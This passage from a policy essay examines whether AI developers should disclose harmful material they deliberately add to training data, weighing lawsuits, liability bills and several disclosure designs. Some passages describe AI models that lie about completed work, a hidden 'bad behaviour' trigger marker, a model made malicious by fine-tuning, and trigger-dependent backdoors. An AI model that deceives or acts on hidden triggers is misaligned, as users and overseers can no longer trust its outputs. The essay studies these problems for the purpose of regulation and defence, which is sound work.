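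The Florida Attorney General's June *Complaint* (2026) describes ChatGPT's training in a few general sentences and covers OpenAI's advertising at far greater length. The state asks the court to enforce a consumer-protection law and end a "public nuisance". The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the state also calls ChatGPT a defective product. California's suit similarly accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

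KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that many families have sued too, and that some of their cases were before a San Francisco court at the start of December. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The developer of the test mixture could make the same argument about an attacker who used batch B. The record of extra weight would show that the developer had deliberately strengthened the model's knowledge of virology, though not that the developer foresaw a particular crime.

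Training data matters much more in suits against companies that make image generators. One class action alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, doesn't use standard filters to remove sexual and abusive material from its data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. This is a claim about carelessness, since a company can skip a filter without wanting the material it would have removed.

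Another suit goes further and accuses xAI of "knowingly" training Grok on images of child sexual abuse. The plaintiff, a survivor whose images circulate online, bases part of her case on the company's data policy. According to Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It*, her complaint alleges that the policy makes public posts on X and Grok's own output eligible for training, and that illegal images Grok posted therefore went back into the model. Eligibility doesn't prove that xAI trained on any particular image, but a complete record of the training data could show whether it did.

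A third group of plaintiffs has added Stability AI to a suit against xAI. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, alleges that Stability AI's open-weight models were trained on abuse images and then became the basis for "nudify" apps. According to Michigan Public (2026), Stability AI said in 2022 that it had filtered sexual content out of its training data, but the plaintiffs allege that it chose not to restrict its more recent models. Lawyers could use a company's earlier filter to show that filtering was practical, so even a disclosure about removing harmful data can later become evidence against the company.

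Plaintiffs have tried a similar argument about text. Families who sued Character.AI in 2024 alleged that it had trained its chatbot on datasets known for toxic conversations and sexual material, and invoked the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". A developer could cite Li and colleagues' experiments in response if it had run similar tests on its own model.

Several bills in Congress could change what injured people have to prove:

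- Under Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, third parties would face fewer obstacles when suing an AI developer, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators liable, in civil and criminal law, when AI agents hack into systems, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
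- A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Senate draft would affect the test mixture most. Its national duty of care would make the developer's reasoning central to many cases. But if the draft also overrode California's AB 2013, the public would lose the only American law that requires developers to publish anything about their training data.

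### Why a developer might keep quiet

Shen and colleagues argue that developers may rationally break a transparency rule if complying exposes them to more serious liability. They discuss copyright and privacy suits, but the reasoning also applies to harmful data. Suppose that losing the boy's case would cost the developer $10 million, and that publishing its reason for using the archive raises the chance of losing by one percentage point. The expected cost of publishing is then $100,000, forty times the maximum penalty of $2,500 for one violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. A court might count many violations, which would narrow the gap.

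Most developers could follow the rule without giving claimants useful evidence, because a description such as "online discussions in English" is accurate but vague. The state suits against OpenAI give developers another reason to be vague. Attorneys general are using the company's own statements about safety as evidence of deception, so if a developer says it added abusive posts to make its model safer, a state could later call that claim false.

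The greater danger is that developers stop investigating. Comparing models trained with and without the archive costs money, and it might show that the archive made the model worse. American negligence law limits the benefit of ignorance, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have known. But punitive damages usually require actual knowledge, and a claimant can't obtain test results that don't exist. Bryce Westlake suggested that dataset builders may already avoid looking for abuse images for a similar reason.

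Staying silent is also a risk, because emails, filter settings and former employees may reveal the archive once a case begins, and a jury could treat the silence as a sign of guilt. A developer with good test results loses its best defence if it keeps no record of them. Developers that expect bad results or haven't tested at all therefore have the strongest incentive to stay quiet, though they are the ones a regulator most needs to hear from.

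### What aviation and medicine suggest

In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction for the approach. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly made the same mistake, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Two years after the crash, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and others report safety problems in confidence.

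NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, so the reports go to an agency that can't punish anyone, and staff remove names before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents are not protected. The system has collected about two million reports, which is good evidence that people will describe their mistakes if the risk to them is low. It is weaker evidence that the reports prevented crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

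Copying these rules exactly would not help much with the test mixture. They protect individuals from a regulator, but a developer mostly fears damages suits. They also exclude deliberate violations, and adding batches A, B and C was deliberate, even though it broke no rule. The aviation model is better suited to a later discovery, such as a developer finding that the archive makes its chatbot abusive in long conversations. A confidential report could warn other developers that use the same archive.

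A 2005 American law gives hospitals protection closer to what a developer would want. Hospitals can send analyses of their errors to patient safety organisations, and injured patients generally can't use those analyses in court, though their own medical records stay available. In the boy's case, a similar rule would protect the developer's later study of what went wrong, but not the training logs, the filter exemption or the pre-release tests.

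American evidence law has a similar rule for repairs. A federal court won't accept a repair made after an accident as proof that the company was at fault, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. Lawmakers could extend the idea to disclosure, so that a claimant couldn't use the published sentence about the archive as proof of negligence.

### Would protection shield careless developers?

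Protecting only the sentence might not persuade a nervous developer to publish it, because the family's lawyers would still learn about the archive from the disclosure and could request the underlying files. But if the law also blocked those files, a developer could protect itself from any suit by disclosing the relevant data first, as the untested developer in the example would with one sentence.

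Lawmakers could set conditions for protection. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would protect developers who publish documents such as model cards from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI, unless the developers acted recklessly. For the test mixture, a sensible condition would be that the developer compared the model with and without the archive before release and kept the results. Rewarding developers for reporting alone would be risky, since Amazon filed hundreds of thousands of abuse-image reports that investigators couldn't use.

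Confidential disclosure to a regulator would reduce the risk of lawsuits without changing anyone's rights. It would disadvantage American claimants more than European ones. In the EU, the conversation and the diagnosis could be enough for the boy's family to request evidence. In the United States, the family would first have to file a complaint with enough factual detail to survive a motion to dismiss, and a public statement about the archive could provide some of that detail.

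Higher penalties for false statements would do little about vague ones, and they work only if somebody finds the falsehood. Shen and colleagues report that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found the wrong amounts of vitamins A and C on the labels of 48% of the products it sampled, yet it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Food companies sometimes sue rivals over false labels, but they can buy a rival's juice and test it, whereas AI companies can't do this with a rival's training data.

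A duty to keep records addresses developers' fear of writing things down more directly. If every developer has to record why it included harmful data and what its tests showed, having a record no longer suggests that the developer had something to hide. Developers should have to keep these records for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, because people can normally claim under the EU directive for that long (25 years for injuries that are slow to appear).

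Some developers would still record as little as they could. American lawmakers could follow the EU and let courts presume causation if a required test or record is missing. In the boy's case, the developer that never compared the two models would then have to prove that the archive had not contributed to the abuse, while the one that ran the tests could rely on the results.

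## Forms a disclosure duty could take, and the arguments over each

No law or bill appears to specifically require developers to disclose whether they deliberately included harmful material in their training data. A government could require this through anything from a tick-box to a full audit, but it would first have to explain why testing the finished model isn't enough.

### The argument for a duty

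The argument depends on four claims:

1. Deliberately including harmful material can change how risky a model is.
2. Outsiders can't learn about it unless the developer tells them.
3. Someone who learned about it would act on the information.
4. The benefit would be greater than the cost.

Experiments support the claim about risk, though harmful data can lower the risk as well as raise it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on 4chan posts was more abusive than the clean one before DPO but less abusive after it. For batch B, the evidence comes from removing data, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were slow to relearn dangerous biology. The effect of tripling the weight of virology papers is inferred from that result. For batch C, the risk depends mostly on how the data is used. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o malicious by training it to imitate 6,000 bad examples,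 while developers routinely make models safer by training them to avoid rejected answers.

There are two practical reasons to limit a disclosure duty to data that developers included deliberately. A developer already knows what it added, so it doesn't have to search 10 trillion tokens to find it. It also expected the material to have a particular effect, which gives outsiders a prediction to test. Risk doesn't explain the limit, because a model learns the same thing from an abusive post whether an employee chose it or a web crawler collected it.

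Outsiders usually depend on the developer for this information because they can learn little about training data from a finished model. EU officials are a partial exception, because they can request a confidential file that would probably mention C and perhaps B.

It is much less certain that anyone would act. The best evidence that someone would is LAION-5B, which LAION withdrew as soon as it heard what the Stanford researchers had found. But those researchers had the whole list of links, and the images were illegal, so the right response was clear. The right response to batch A is less obvious. A school might reject a homework app because its model had trained on racial abuse, then choose one that produced more abuse. A specialist tester could make better use of the same information.

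Whether the benefit of disclosure exceeds its cost depends on the form of the duty. The experiments on harmful data don't help much in judging this, because they measured how models responded to the data, not how buyers or regulators would respond to a disclosure.

### What food labels suggest

Nutrition labels inspired many calls for AI transparency, and Shen and colleagues use them to show how disclosure rules fail. They describe gaps between a rule's aims and the information it requires, between the rule and its enforcement, and between the information and any change in people's behavior.

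A former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained that understanding a food label took "the hermeneutic abilities of a Talmudic scholar", because lobbying and compromise had shaped the labels. Training-data rules have a similar problem with harmful data, because their drafters were thinking mainly about copyright, privacy and bias.

Anyone drafting a rule on harmful data would have to choose its aim first. If the aim is to make chatbots less abusive, the toxicity scores of the base and finished models matter more than the number of forum posts. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can correct for the data during training. If the aim is to find out whether a model learned to lie, the rule has to cover how the transcripts were labeled and at what stage of training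 they were used.

Enforcement of food labels has been weak. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture stopped checking labels by random sampling, and federal law gives consumers no right to sue over a false label. Shen and colleagues recommend that a data disclosure law put one agency in charge, give it enough resources and set penalties in proportion to the violation. They also warn against requiring disclosures that nobody can verify, and a stated purpose as vague as "for safety" would be ruled out on that basis.

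Even accurate information may change little. After US law required food companies to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting. An AI developer could protect itself the same way, by declaring every category of harmful data for every model. Disclosures may also overwhelm readers, as the 50 disclosure forms for federal home loans overwhelm American borrowers. And customers who object to a practice may have no alternative if all the capable models were trained on much the same web pages.

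Shen and colleagues suggest designing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can explain them to everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab already does this by grading the training-data summaries that the EU requires. Readers would learn more about harmful data from those grades if the summary template covered it.

### Testing the model instead

The main alternative is to regulate a model's behavior instead of its training data. Models harm users through their output, and the same data can lead to very different output depending on what the developer does to the model afterwards. A test for abuse could catch an abusive model whether the cause was a forum archive, an ordinary web crawl or a faulty reward, and it would still be useful after training methods changed. Anyone with access to the model could repeat the test, while hardly anyone can check a statement about the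 data. Developers could also keep their methods secret, and a company that found a safe use for harmful data wouldn't have to fear bad publicity.

Some legislators already define the problem by its results. A bill on advanced AI before the Illinois General Assembly defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition doesn't depend on how the model acquired the expertise.

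China has considered strict limits on training data. A draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, would bar developers from collecting data from a source if more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy" information. An earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, explains that this term mainly covers 29 types of safety risk. An archive of abusive posts would very likely exceed the limit. A developer would have to leave out the archive even if the developer's own tests showed that including it made the finished model less abusive.

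Such limits may also be hard to enforce. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the final Chinese standard, questions whether the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

### What tests miss

Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it. At that rate, a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day would misbehave about 100 times a day.

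Larger tests help less when the behaviour depends on a trigger, as it did in some of Dubiński and colleagues' models. A tester who didn't know what was in the data would have had little reason to word questions to resemble the training examples.

The best argument for disclosure is that testers can use a description of the training data to decide what to test. A tester who knew about batch A could try long conversations that gradually take on the style of the forum. One who knew about batch C could put the "bad behaviour" marker into a prompt, which nobody would do by chance, and see whether the model started to lie.

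The argument is weaker for batch B, because everyone already knows to test for help with biological weapons. For a model that anyone can download, a regulator could also require a relearning test like O'Brien and colleagues'. The test would measure the danger more directly than a count of virology papers, and a government that could require only one of the two should choose the test.

A test result can also go out of date when another company changes the model. Downstream developers, who build products on someone else's model, often fine-tune it, and Baines and colleagues showed that very little data can be enough to undo earlier training. A downstream developer that knew about batch C could check whether its own fine-tuning had undone what the model learned about lying.

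The problem is worse if the downstream developer starts from the base model, which learned abuse from batch A and lacks the post-training that suppresses it. The downstream developer could not learn how the base model behaves from the original developer's test results for its finished chatbot.

### What lawmakers, campaigners and companies want

Most proposals for disclosing training data concern copyright. *AI Cos. Would Have To Disclose Training Under Bipartisan Bill* (Weld, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would make companies tell the US Copyright Office which copyrighted works they used. New York's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act* (BillTrack50, 2025) would require a high-level summary much like California's.

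A bill in the US House of Representatives comes closer to covering harmful data. Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* in March. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, to write rules for models that have more than 10 million monthly users or meet other thresholds. Developers would describe the sources, size and composition of their data and the risks they foresee from the model. They would also report test results, including how the model handles questions about biological weapons, cybersecurity and vulnerable groups such as children.

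The bill combines a description of the training data with tests of the trained model, but it has no item on harmful data. So the developer of the test mixture could describe its three batches as forum text, scientific papers and synthetic data.

Parts of the bill would suit batch B well. Some information would go only to the FTC, and developers could redact details to protect public safety if they briefly justified each redaction. But the bill also exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the term. If the term means a model with public training data, the exemption does little harm, because anyone can search the data. If it means any model that people can download, it would exempt the models for which the choice of biology data matters most.

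Campaigners have a good case for disclosure as a modest first step. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology calls it "the lightest touch mode of regulation available", since a developer can still train on whatever the law allows. The group wants the public to be able to distinguish datasets linked to suicidal thoughts from datasets curated to prevent them, which comes close to asking developers what their harmful data is for. Johnston suggests that disclosure may also help companies, because writing a disclosure makes them examine their data and leaves a record that could lead them to change. The developer already knows what it added in batches A, B and C, so the benefit there would come from having to justify the choice.

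Developers can reply that a short public description will make a sound technique look reckless. Amazon's reports of abuse images in training data made its models look worse than its rivals', which supports this argument. Developers also object to the work involved. PYMNTS reports that they have resisted copyright disclosure because they fear lawsuits and because identifying tens of millions of works is expensive and complicated. If the duty covered only data included deliberately, developers would avoid most of that work but could still face lawsuits.

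Companies have been more willing to make promises about child abuse images, where nobody disputes the harm. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) covers companies that promised to keep such images out of their training data. After a year, Thorn reported that leading companies had filtered several datasets, but warned that general filters for adult content can miss abuse images. A similar promise about abusive text would be harder to write, because some developers have evidence that training on it helps.

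Matulionyte's *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* examines publishing datasets, publishing summaries and having datasets certified, and argues that each may suit some datasets but not others. The same applies to the test mixture. The developer could publish all of batch A, which is already public, but publishing batch B would breach its licence and be plainly unwise.

### Five designs compared

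The table compares five designs, starting with the least demanding.

| Design | Usefulness | Risk of misuse | Trade secrets | Cost to small and open developers | Danger to sound safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new duty | Depends on tests and existing rules | None added | Protected | None | None added |
| Public yes or no for each category | Very low | Very low | Protected | Very low | High |
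| Public statement of category, rough amount, stage and purpose | High for A and C, moderate for B | Low if sources stay broad | Some exposure | Low, unless it requires new tests | Moderate |
| Confidential report to a regulator | High for the regulator, none for the public | Low if the regulator keeps it secure | Mostly protected | Moderate | Low |
| Confidential report with audit | Highest, because someone checks it | Slightly higher, as more people see the details | Mostly protected | High | Low |

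The case against a new duty is that the science is young. Most of the experiments date from 2025 or 2026, so a law written now might lock in the wrong categories. The EU could also do more with the rules it has. The AI Office could ask developers which sources they exempted from their filters and why, since developers already have to record how they selected their data. But this wouldn't help with small open models, which the EU exempts from the confidential file, or with models in countries that don't require such a file.

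A yes-or-no list is the worst of the five forms. Nearly every chatbot developer trains on refusals and rejected answers, so nearly all of them would have to tick "misbehaviour examples". Most would also tick "hazardous data" if the category included ordinary virology. Readers would learn almost nothing from these answers. The list would also discourage good work, because a "yes" to "toxic data" would look like an admission of wrongdoing, and a developer with a careful reason for using batch A might drop it to avoid ticking the box.

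### A public entry for the test mixture

A fuller statement avoids most of these problems. The example entry below assumes that the developer spread A and B throughout pretraining, used B three times and added C near the end.

| | Batch A | Batch B | Batch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Abusive posts from a public forum archive | Licensed virology and toxicology papers | AI-written transcripts of an assistant lying and cheating |
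| Amount | 1 to 10 billion tokens, used once | 1 to 10 billion tokens, used three times | 1 to 10 billion tokens, used once |
| Stage | All of pretraining | All of pretraining | Late pretraining |
| Treatment | Exempt from the toxicity filter, no label | Extra weight, no label | Each transcript follows a marker meaning "bad behaviour" |
| Purpose | Lower the finished model's score on a named toxicity test | Improve answers about vaccines and poisoning | Reduce false claims about completed work |
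| Results to publish | Toxicity of the base and finished models | Score on dangerous biology before and after brief fine-tuning | Rate of such claims, with and without the marker in the prompt |
| For the regulator only | Exact share of the data | Titles of the papers | Wording of the marker and the instructions for writing the transcripts |

The public part wouldn't help an attacker much. It would reveal some of the developer's methods to competitors, but not the exact share of abusive training data that worked best. Stating each purpose as a measurable aim would also make the duty easier to defend against a compelled-speech claim in the United States.

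The rule would need a practical test for what belongs in the entry. For toxic and hazardous data, the entry could cover any source the developer added for its harmful content, exempted from its own filter or gave extra weight. For misbehaviour examples, the developer should list every dataset, however small, that trains the model to imitate bad behaviour. It could cover ordinary refusals and rejected answers in one standard line.

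Reporting how harmful data affected a model could cost far more than describing the data. To show the effect of one batch, a developer needs a comparison model trained without it, and developers are unlikely to train a full-sized model twice for a disclosure. The rule could accept a comparison between smaller models if the developer states their size. A university project might report only the tests it can afford and say that it made no comparison.

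Fear of lawsuits would still tempt developers to write vaguely or avoid the material altogether. The PROACTIV bill on child abuse images, now before the US Congress, offers a possible compromise. As drafted, it would block lawsuits over detecting, removing and reporting such images under an official framework, except where a company was reckless, grossly negligent or worse. Lawmakers could similarly block lawsuits over filing an honest entry while leaving developers liable for harm their models cause. They would have to write the protection more broadly, because the PROACTIV bill covers only data collected with crawlers or scrapers, which would leave out the licensed papers in B and the transcripts in C.

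### Reporting in confidence

A confidential report could contain the whole table, including the last row. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* already marks which items developers must offer to companies building on the model and which they give to the authorities only on request. A report on deliberate inclusion would be more useful if it were due before release, because officials can't request details of a batch that nobody suspects exists.

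The regulator would need the power to reject incomplete reports. Pfefferkorn calculates that Amazon's AI division filed about 84 abuse-image reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in early 2025. But the reports lacked details investigators needed. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was planning a better form, but that any form's usefulness depends on what information companies choose to enter. For batch C, the regulator could refuse a report until the developer supplied the marker's wording.

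The recipient should also be independent of AI companies and shouldn't need their money, because it has to challenge their accounts of their own training data. Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, according to The Star. This doesn't appear to have softened NCMEC's response, since its staff criticised Amazon publicly.

Keeping the report entirely secret would also cause problems. The company behind the homework app couldn't learn about the abusive posts, outside researchers couldn't check whether the developer's explanation made sense, and the public couldn't tell if the regulator did nothing. A short public entry with a confidential annex would avoid these problems without exposing the titles in batch B.

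An audit would add the most assurance but cost the most. Most small developers could not afford one with full access to the data and training records. A narrower audit could check only the filter settings, repeat counts and labels behind each entry. The regulator could pay for it and choose a few models at random each year, so that every developer faced some chance of inspection. The regulator would need a secure budget for this, given that the American food agencies abandoned their own random checks.

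Developers that publish all their training data could skip the confidential report, because anyone can inspect the files. They should still publish the purpose of each harmful batch, because people can't learn it from the files alone.
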